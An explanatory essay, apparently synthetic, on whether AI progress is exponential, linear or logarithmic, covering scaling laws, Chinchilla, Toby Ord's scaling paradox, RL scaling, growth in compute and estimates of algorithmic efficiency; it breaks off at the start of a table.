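# Is AI progress exponential or logarithmic, and can AI devise its own algorithms?

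## What "exponential" and "logarithmic" mean when applied to AI progress

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the growth over time in what computer systems can do, such as writing a working program, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Few people dispute that there has been a lot of progress since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, but observers disagree about whether it has been exponential, linear or logarithmic, usually because they plot different quantities. AI systems already help develop the methods companies use to build AI systems, and if they could do that work alone, the shape of the curve might change.

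Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers. During training, the program makes predictions about a mass of example data, and the numbers are adjusted slightly after each mistake. Running a model means giving it an input and getting an output. Training and running both take compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, which here mostly means one for training or running models. A better algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute.

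### Five curve shapes

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in each equal step, and exponentially if each equal step multiplies it by the same factor. Exponential growth can be slow. A savings account that earns 1% a year, compounded, grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

The logarithm is the inverse of the exponential. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of 10 that equals that number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. When an output is logarithmic in some input, each tenfold increase in the input adds the same amount to the output. Each doubling also adds a fixed amount, but a smaller one. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, starts out almost exponential, is nearly straight in the middle, and then flattens towards a ceiling.

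In the table below the input doubles from each column to the next.

| Input (x) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 10x | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Exponential: 2^x | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Logarithmic: 10 × log₂ x | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Power law: 10 × √x | 10 | 14 | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| S-shaped, ceiling at 100: 100 / (1 + 2^(8−x)) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 50 | 99.6 |

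The logarithmic and power-law rows look similar over this range and meet at 40, but they diverge at larger inputs. At an input of 1,024, the logarithmic formula gives 100 and the power law gives 320. Distinguishing them therefore requires data over a wide range of inputs.

The S-shaped row can also mislead at its early end. Up to an input of 4, it grows by nearly the same factors as the exponential row, so someone with only those three columns could not tell which curve they were on. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. The essay grants that this is technically true, since no process can grow forever, and gives the classic example of total cases in an epidemic, which multiply until the disease starts to run out of people to infect. But knowing that a curve must eventually flatten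 is very little help in predicting whether it will do so next year or after another thousandfold increase.

Benchmark scores have a known ceiling of 100%. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* (2026) uses this ceiling to criticize the exponential curves that Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School, had fitted to four benchmarks. One of them was GDPval, which rates models against human experts. Mollick's curve for it doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026, so it was due to pass 100% around 21 April. The post points out that, on this curve, AI would be beating the experts 110% of the time by the summer. Mollick had conceded elsewhere that he "technically" meant logistic improvement, which follows an S-shaped curve.

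The criticism is right about the scores, but the post also treats the S-shape as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly, which doesn't follow. A student who moves from 90% to 95% on an easy exam may have learned more that year than in the year he went from 50% to 80%, but the exam has too few hard questions left to show it. Gregory Lewis (2026) makes the same objection in *General capability – and capabilities generally – have no good y-axis*, arguing that a slowdown near the top of a benchmark does not prove that AI progress is stalling.

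Lewis's wider complaint is that "exponential" presupposes a scale of measurement. Saying that something improves by equal amounts requires a scale on which each unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. Saying that something doubles also requires a true zero. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because the zero on that scale is a convention. Compute, money and hours have true zeros, but capability in general has no agreed scale, so "AI is improving exponentially" has no definite meaning until someone names the quantity being measured.

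### What logarithmic returns cost

In AI, claims of exponential growth usually describe growth over time, while claims of logarithmic growth usually describe growth relative to compute or money. Both can easily be true. Real trouble comes when people misread "logarithmic" as good news about cost.

In *OpenAI CEO*, a message to an online discussion group, Clark (2025) reported a claim by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that intelligence grows as the logarithm of computation. Clark concluded that "a small increase in computer power leads to a big increase in intelligence". Two other members of the group, Russell Standish and Brent Meeker, pointed out within hours that he had it backwards, and Clark admitted to Standish that he had mangled the quotation.

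Suppose that a developer starts with 1 unit of compute and that each tenfold increase adds 10 points to some score. The first 10 points require 9 extra units, the next 10 require 90, and the 10 after that require 900. Equal gains therefore require exponentially growing compute. Toby Ord starts from this relationship in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* to argue that good-looking charts of AI performance conceal poor returns.

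Charts and vocabulary both add to the confusion. Researchers often plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. A logarithmic relation then appears as a straight line, and a reader who misses the axis labels will think the returns to compute are steady. Biologists sometimes call the phase in which bacteria multiply exponentially "logarithmic growth", because its curve is straight when the vertical axis is logarithmic.

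A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so "logarithmic" progress does not imply a plateau. The curve keeps climbing as long as someone keeps multiplying the input, and the practical limit is the budget or the supply of chips.

### Altman's three observations

The claim that Clark garbled comes from *Three Observations*, a short post that Altman published in February 2025. The post uses a logarithm, an exponential and something steeper than either to describe the same technology.

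Altman opens by saying that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He mainly means training compute, data and the compute used to run the model. He adds that the gains are continuous and predictable, and that the scaling laws behind them (fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources used) hold over many orders of magnitude. He names no unit of intelligence, so, given Lewis's point about rulers, his statement is better read as a rule of thumb about test results than as a law about intelligence.

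He then says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and compares this with Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, which he puts at a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6-fold a year. His evidence is the price per token (a short piece of text, the unit by which companies bill), which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is much faster than tenfold a year, which would give a drop of only about 30-fold over eighteen months. But the price includes whatever margin the seller chooses, so it may not track cost exactly, and GPT-4o was a different model from GPT-4 rather than the same one made cheaper.

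The post's claims that intelligence is getting exponentially more expensive and exponentially cheaper are compatible because they concern different levels of capability. Each equal step up in the best model's capability takes a multiple of the previous spending, while the level that was best last year now costs a fraction of what it did.

Altman's last observation is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning it grows by a larger factor at each step. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future, a conclusion that depends heavily on this claim about value. If each step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last, the spending keeps paying for itself only if each step is also worth about ten times as much as the last. Super-exponential value would eventually grow that fast,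 but value that only doubled with each step would fall behind the cost immediately.

Yet Altman gives no figures for this observation. Standish, in his reply to Clark, doubted that it had any basis beyond "helping his share price", and said that such things usually grow quadratically, as in Metcalfe's law, where the value of a network grows with the square of its number of users. Quadratic growth is far too slow to keep up with costs that rise tenfold. Standish gave no data either. So people can measure the logarithmic relationship and the falling prices, but in February 2025 the claim on which the investment case most depends was closer to a forecast.

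### One process, several shapes

Altman's logarithm relates capability to resources, so progress over time also depends on how fast those resources grow. For some years, AI companies have increased their compute roughly exponentially. If each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount of capability and takes a fixed number of months, capability rises by the same amount in each such period. Progress that is logarithmic in resources is therefore linear in time, as long as the resources keep multiplying at the same rate.

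To compare these shapes using invented numbers, suppose the compute behind the best model grows 5-fold a year, and a capability index rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose also that the length of task the best model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles with every 5 points on the index.

The index rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is about 0.7, so a 5-fold increase each year adds about 7 points. Task length doubles every 5 points, so 7 points is 1.4 doublings, or about 2.6-fold growth a year. After four years, the developer uses 625 times as much compute, the index has risen 28 points in equal yearly steps, and the length of tasks the model can do has grown from one hour to about 48 hours.

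Progress over these four years is logarithmic if you plot the index against compute, linear if you plot the index against time, and exponential if you plot task length against time. If you plot task length against compute, you get a power law, because each tenfold increase in compute multiplies task length by 4. All four descriptions are correct and apply to the same machines.

Real measurements show a similar pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen in a roughly straight line, while the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, has risen exponentially. Lewis calls the two graphs essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis. He doesn't think either axis is the true one, and the invented example gives no reason to prefer one. A buyer who pays for labour by the hour might reasonably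 care about task length, and someone who wants to know whether models are getting smarter at a steady rate might prefer the index, if they trust its units.

Suppose that, in the same example, the money for ever larger computers runs out and compute grows only about 1.6-fold a year, Altman's figure for Moore's law. The index then rises 2 points a year instead of 7. Task length still grows exponentially, but it doubles every two and a half years instead of about every nine months. Neither curve reaches a limit, and the logarithmic relationship between compute and the index is unchanged, but someone used to the old pace would probably call it a plateau.

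### What "without human direction" means

So far, everything that drives the curve comes from people, who raise money, buy chips and think of better methods. The second question is whether an AI system can produce an algorithm that lowers the compute required for a given level of AI performance, with no person making the important choices. A research project involves at least five such choices, and "without human direction" can refer to any of them.

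1. Who sets the goal? Somebody decides that cheaper training is worth pursuing, ahead of everything else the same chips could do.
2. Who has the idea? Somebody thinks of a change to the training procedure that might help.
3. Who runs the experiment? Somebody writes the code, picks the settings, launches the runs and fixes what breaks.
4. Who judges the result? Somebody decides what counts as an improvement and whether an apparent one is real, a fluke or a flaw in the test.
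5. Who adopts it? Somebody puts the new method into the next large training run, where a mistake could waste a great deal of money.

An AI system might make only one of these choices. A program may generate thousands of candidate algorithms, but the people who wrote the test that scores them have decided much of what the search can find. In *Three Observations*, Altman imagined a software engineering agent, a model that acts over many steps with tools, which could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does on tasks of up to a couple of days. He wrote that it would "not have the biggest new ideas" and would need "lots of human supervision and direction". On the list above, such an agent would run the experiment, while people would still supply the larger ideas and presumably most of the goals and judgements.

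The division of labour between people and AI affects the speed of research as well as who gets credit for it. If the choices left to people take one week of a five-week project, an AI system could make the project at most five times as fast, even if it did everything else instantly. To speed it up further, people would have to work faster or hand over more of the choices.

Algorithms affect the curve because halving the compute required for a given result has the same effect as doubling the hardware. In the earlier example with invented numbers, compute grows 5-fold a year. If better algorithms also double efficiency every year, the combined factor is 10 and the index rises 10 points a year, so the line is steeper but still straight. If better models are also better at designing algorithms, efficiency might instead double in the first year, triple in the second and quadruple in the third.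 The combined factors would then be 10, 15 and 20, and the index would gain 10 points, then 11.8, then 13. The line would curve upwards, and task length would grow faster than exponentially.

In the second case, unlike in the first, an input to progress grows directly with capability. Money and chips can also respond to capability, but only through investors and factories. This difference matters especially to those who think the returns to compute are poor. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reader's notes on the forum LessWrong, summarises Ord as arguing that progress will stall fairly soon unless the next generation or two of models speed up AI research, or somebody finds a new way to scale.

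Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with each improvement making the next one easier to get. The sequence of doubling, tripling and quadrupling simply assumes that this happens. One could equally assume the opposite. The easiest improvements may be found first, and if the remaining ones get harder to find faster than the models get better at finding them, the yearly factors shrink towards 1 and the index's growth slows to the 7 points a year that hardware alone provides.

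## What more compute buys

The scaling laws behind Altman's logarithm describe how well a model predicts the next token of a text, which is a much narrower thing than intelligence. During pre-training, traditionally the most expensive stage of training, a language model works through a huge body of text and at every point gives a probability to each token that might come next. Loss is the average penalty for these predictions, where the penalty for each one is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right token a 5% chance has a loss of about 3, and a model that always gave it a 100% chance would have a loss of zero.

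### The 2020 scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When they picked the best model size for each compute budget and had plenty of data, loss followed a power law:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

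The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and details such as the number of layers in the model made little difference.

With an exponent of −0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, or 20 doublings, because 20 × 0.05 = 1. The table below applies the law to a model that starts with a loss of 3. Its last row converts each loss back into the probability that the model typically gives to the right token.

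| Compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.38 | 2.12 | 1.89 | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| Typical probability of the right token | 5.0% | 6.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 18.5% | 22.2% |

The cuts in loss shrink slowly, from 0.33 at the first step to 0.18 at the last, whereas a strict logarithm would make them equal. The gains in probability, which come from the same losses, grow slowly, from 1.9 points to 3.7. Over a few steps, "logarithmic" is a fair summary of either row, though the returns are slightly worse than logarithmic in loss and slightly better in probability.

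Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to end, since nobody can predict text perfectly. They also found that their own equations contradicted each other at larger scales. They recommended using most of any extra compute for bigger models and increasing the training data slowly. At around a trillion parameters, the compute law predicted a lower loss than so little data could support. They estimated that the conflict would arise at about 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten. Developers have since gone well past that point (the estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25), but by then a better way to divide compute between model size and data was available.

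### A floor under the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with three terms:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. E is the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. After "She opened the", the next word might be "door", "letter" or "window", and no amount of training would let a model predict with certainty which one the writer chose. The second term is the extra loss from using a model of limited size, which can't capture every regularity in the language. The third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

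Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs about 6ND operations. On a fixed compute budget, a bigger model must therefore be trained on less text. For ten times the compute, Kaplan recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan's use of one training schedule for runs of every length, which made the results of shorter runs worse than they could have been.

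They tested their recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

The paper's constants were a little off, however. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the same formula to them.

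| | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

The original team's fitting program stopped too early, as a lead author later confirmed, and rounding the constants for publication further worsened the fit. The old constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The new constants give a best ratio of around 20, so the formula now agrees with the team's other two methods.

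With the corrected constants, there also seems to be less room for improvement. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.23 above the floor with the old constants (before rounding), but only 0.16 above a higher floor with the new ones. If developers split their compute well between model size and data, the new constants imply that each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining excess, and that halving the excess takes roughly 50 times the compute. Because the floor makes up over nine tenths of the total loss, no amount of compute would halve the total, and a tenfold increase over Chinchilla's compute lowers it by less than 3%, compared with 11% under Kaplan's law.

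These are extrapolations from a curve fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such a law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the Hoffmann formula directly by fitting it to training runs that used less compute and predicting the results of runs that used more. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The fitting method is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (October 2026).

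### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thinks that people have badly misread these results. In *The Scaling Paradox*, which Forethought published in January 2025, he starts with Kaplan's main chart, where cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute. Progress looks steady on the chart because the loss falls in a straight diagonal line from one corner to the other. But both axes are logarithmic, and the plotting software stretched each of them to fill the frame, even though the compute axis covers many orders of magnitude and the loss axis about half of one.

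Ord then defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, which makes the required compute grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the compute it needs grows as a fixed power of its size, and intractable if the compute grows exponentially. But the powers they have in mind are rarely higher than 3. The maths scores of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scaled even worse, since each equal gain in percentage points required multiplying the compute. Exponential growth in compute for linear gains is what one expects from brute force. For example, a thief who tries every combination on a lock needs ten times as long for each extra digit.

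How poor these returns look depends partly on how progress is measured. Ord thinks the Hoffmann results make matters worse, because their curve bends away from a straight line even when both axes are logarithmic. But a floor on the loss produces such a bend by itself, and subtracting the floor straightens the line. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and halving that distance takes 50 times as much compute, not a million times. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, but it could also be defined as the typical probability assigned to the right token. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, that probability rises from 0.25% to 5%, so the same million-fold increase in compute doubles accuracy on Ord's definition and multiplies it by 20 on the other. Progress still takes a lot of compute on any of these measures, and Ord's argument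 requires only that each fixed gain means multiplying the compute.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replies in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that returns to scale have always diminished in Ord's sense, so the news would be results that fall below the known power law. That is the right test for claims that scaling has suddenly stopped working, but it doesn't really answer Ord, who objects to how much compute it takes to move along the curve and never claimed that models had fallen below it. Gwern's test also needs a curve that people can trust far beyond the data, and the Hoffmann formula's poor long-range predictions make the test harder to apply.

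Small cuts in loss can bring large gains in useful ability. Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020, comparing it to an economy, whose smooth growth doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. Chinchilla and Gopher give a rough idea of the size of the effect. The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss at about 1.97 and Gopher's at about 2.00, a difference of little more than 1%, but Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher on the exam questions. This is only one pair of models, and the losses come from the formula rather than a direct comparison. Still, the result suggests that the percentage cut in loss is a poor guide to what users gain.

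Ord accepts much of this, and allows that real-world value may scale far better than the technical measures. Whether it does is harder to establish. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a reader named Ben West raised OpenAI's argument that the value of its models is rising exponentially along with their costs. OpenAI had published two graphs in which compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. Ord replied that if compute were driving revenue, the two would have to be almost exactly proportional, which would be a remarkable fluke given how weakly loss responds to compute. He thought it more likely that revenue determines how much compute the company can afford. He seems right that the graphs can't show whether compute drives revenue or revenue drives compute, and neither he nor West had a direct measurement of how value changes with capability.

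Compute also gets cheaper. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes "logical compute", the amount of work that enters the scaling law, from the electricity, time and hardware needed to carry it out. Better chips and software can reduce these resources without changing the logical compute. If efficiency doubles every two years, a training run that costs ten times too much today becomes affordable in about six and a half years. Ord answers that such gains lower only the constant factor in the cost. At any given date, ten times the logical compute still costs ten times as much.

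That is true, but a company doesn't need infinitely many steps, and it can afford quite a few if the constant keeps falling. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when its cost explodes as the problem grows without limit. Ord explains the laboratories' enthusiasm in much this way. In 2020, a big company could still afford a run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible rewards were enormous. He concludes that AI progress is impressive as a function of time but unimpressive as a function of resources, which seems fair on the evidence about pre-training.

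### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, developers have put compute to two newer uses. The first is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct attempts. The second comes after training, when the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It does this for every question, and each extra token of reasoning uses more compute.

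For these uses, researchers usually plot benchmark scores instead of loss. Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* takes its estimates from charts that OpenAI released for o1 and its successor, o3. The scores are for AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in compute.

| Use of compute | Increase | Score before and after | Points per tenfold increase |
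|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning (o1) | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| RL (o1) | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | about 16 |
| RL (o1 through o3) | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | about 16 |

The points lie on roughly straight lines against a logarithmic compute axis, so over this range the returns are logarithmic. The RL line is about half as steep as the line for longer reasoning, so moving from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the RL compute but only 100 times the reasoning compute. Ord found that scores rose similarly with longer reasoning in Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, although some combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80%. Since no score can exceed 100%, he takes the straight lines to be the middle of an S-curve.

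Scaling up RL was worthwhile at first, despite the shallow slope, because RL used so little compute. If o1's RL used only 1% as much compute as pre-training, then ten times as much RL raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run take 5.5 times as much. In July 2025 the developer xAI presented a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord guesses that an improvement as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would now take about a million times more RL compute, which is out of reach. That figure combines rough exchange rates from several sources, so it could easily be off by a few orders of magnitude.

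*How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in February 2026, disputes the estimates. It points out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart, and that Ord took his slopes from a handful of points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one set of published experiments, a newer method improved scores more than twice as steeply as GRPO, an established one, though the experiments used far less compute than o1 did. If the RL line were twice as steep, Ord's headline 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold.

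Evidence on how reinforcement learning (RL) scales with compute was limited. According to a blog note, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) is the first structured attempt to measure this, and earlier work often produced conflicting findings.

Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year, but concedes that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models.

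This is good evidence that a user who waits will pay less for the same result. It is weaker evidence about the cost of advancing the frontier, which was Ord's main subject. Epoch AI partly agrees with him on that. It notes that RL can enable a model to do tasks that no amount of reasoning would have let it do before, but accepts that these gains come largely with longer chains of reasoning, which add to the cost of every use.

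In the February 2026 discussion, Ord's conclusion was more modest than his million-fold figure might suggest. He expected compute scaling to become about half as important to AI progress, and he accepted that somebody might find a new way to scale. He thought RL had room for perhaps two more tenfold increases and expected appreciable slowing from 2027, so rapid progress in 2026 does not contradict his forecast.

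Returns look logarithmic for both RL and longer reasoning, at least across the two to four orders of magnitude that Ord could read off the charts. The slopes are much less certain than the shape. Lu notes that researchers have not agreed on a mathematical form for either, and the data does not yet span the eight orders of magnitude that support the pre-training law. People also get diminishing returns from thinking longer. Ord has since asked whether a model gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the hours, which would be a fairer standard than linear returns.

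### No time axis

None of these formulas includes time as a variable. The Hoffmann formula gives the expected loss for a given number of parameters and tokens, so forecasting when a model will reach a particular loss requires a separate assumption about how fast compute becomes available.

Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, supplies one. Suppose a developer uses the same amount of power every year, while better hardware and algorithms double the compute from each unit of energy g times a year. Compute then accumulates faster and faster, and after t years the loss, as a fraction of its starting value, is:

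[1 + (2^(gt) − 1)/(g × ln 2)]^(−0.048)

The expression in square brackets is the total compute so far divided by the first year's, and 0.048 is Lu's version of Kaplan's exponent. Cutting the loss by 32% takes about 3,000 times the first year's compute. Efficiency gains shorten the time this takes without changing the diminishing returns. It takes about 3,000 years on the same machines with no gains, about 20 years if efficiency doubles every two years, and six years if it doubles twice a year.

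Lu's example target, a fall in loss from 1.0 to 0.68, is doubtful because both numbers are far below the floor of 1.7 to 1.8 that the Hoffmann formula implies. Losses aren't strictly comparable across different texts or ways of splitting text into tokens, but the gap is large enough to suggest that no model could reach that target on ordinary text. The 2026 paper restores the floor and tracks only the loss above it. The point about time still holds, because the pace at which this excess falls also depends on how often efficiency doubles. Lu treats that rate as an input to the model and acknowledges that AI has no single agreed figure for it.

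## How fast compute and algorithmic efficiency have grown

Lu's formula requires a growth rate, and we have a fairly good estimate for physical compute. The compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a tenfold increase about every 17 months. Better training methods increase what this compute can achieve, but estimates of the increase vary widely, and some of the gain that researchers credit to better methods may come from larger training runs.

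### Spending, chips and power

Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, training for longer and buying better hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year, and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together these would increase training compute about 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed rate. So most of the growth comes from higher spending, which can't grow faster than the economy forever.

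The best public figures for a single company come from OpenAI, which has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts that power into equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip behind much of the 2023 AI boom.

| OpenAI at the end of | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power (gigawatts) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
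| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.7 million |

Power roughly tripled each year, but computing capacity grew about 4-fold because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Colossus 2, a single data centre in Memphis, has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

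These figures are for total capacity, which a developer divides between experiments, training runs and answering users. The largest training run can grow faster or slower than the total, and less public data is available on it after early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4x to 6x a year (90% interval). In mid-2026, the largest run it knew of was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is about 25 times the estimate for GPT-4, which came out 28 months before Grok 4, so the largest known run grew about 4x a year over that period.

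Outsiders have mostly indirect evidence of how much compute went into closed models released in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) introduced estimates of the total computing capacity of five leading developers, but not of the compute used for any one model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd took the price of Anthropic's Mythos, about five times higher, as a hint that the model was about five times larger, and thought its training run might have been a one-off jump. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho wrote that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Neither writer had figures from the developers. The 5x trend in training compute is well supported up to 2025, but largely extrapolated for 2026.

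### Effective compute

Researchers measure the gains from better methods and from more hardware in the same unit, compute. They fix a level of performance, such as a loss or a benchmark score, and divide the compute an old method needs to reach it by the compute a new method needs. This ratio is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the gain since some reference date.

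Suppose that reaching a certain score took 10^25 operations in 2023 and takes 10^24 today. Efficiency has risen tenfold, so a run that uses 10^25 operations today has an effective compute of 10^26 in 2023 terms. It should perform as well as a run of 10^26 operations would have with 2023 methods.

Ho compared GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which came five years later and took about as much compute to train but scores much higher on MMLU. He worked out how much extra compute GPT-3 would have needed to match that score, based on how MMLU scores rise with compute among OpenAI's other models. The result implies that algorithmic efficiency grew 2x to 5x a year.

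The price of using a model is separate from the efficiency of training one, and it can fall much faster. Lu cites a figure for each. The efficiency of training an image classifier to the standard of AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012, doubled every 16 months until 2019. The price of running a language model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years.

### Estimates from 3x to 60x a year

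The usual starting point for language models is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to several hundred published models. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose nearly 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists two similar figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4x a year, and a study of falling prices for openly available models estimated about 3x after allowing for cheaper hardware.

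Estimates based on benchmarks tend to be higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models into a single capability scale, then used the models' compute and release dates to estimate how fast efficiency grew. Their main method gives 6x a year, with confidence intervals across model families ranging from 2x to 50x. Two alternative methods give about 10x and 20x.

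The highest figure comes from Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The title of his *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* somewhat overstates his view. The median of the trends he measured was 16× a year, and his overall guess for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

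Scher's figure measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Catching up can be much easier than advancing the frontier because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the original BERT model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. That looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold, but it excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also needs a stronger model to copy, so it can't by itself produce a model more capable than any before it.

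A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found it plausible that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 16 to 26 each year, but thought these figures overstated algorithmic progress. One reason was that developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks. Another was that later models have more often had reasoning training, though a reply argued that this is itself an algorithmic advance, as earlier changes in model design were.

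Much of the spread comes from poor data. One method picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it, and fits a line to their compute over time. With few models on each line, the slope can be implausible. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

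The other main method fits a formula to all the models at once, so its estimate depends on the formula's assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given date. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also train the largest models, the formula attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to model size, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they train smaller models instead, the estimate is too high. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, showed that this bias could be large, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his estimate.

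*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also provides its own estimate, about 3.5x a year, as a by-product. The table lists the main figures, with most of the ranges taken from Ho's essay.

| Source | Gain per year | Range | Covers |
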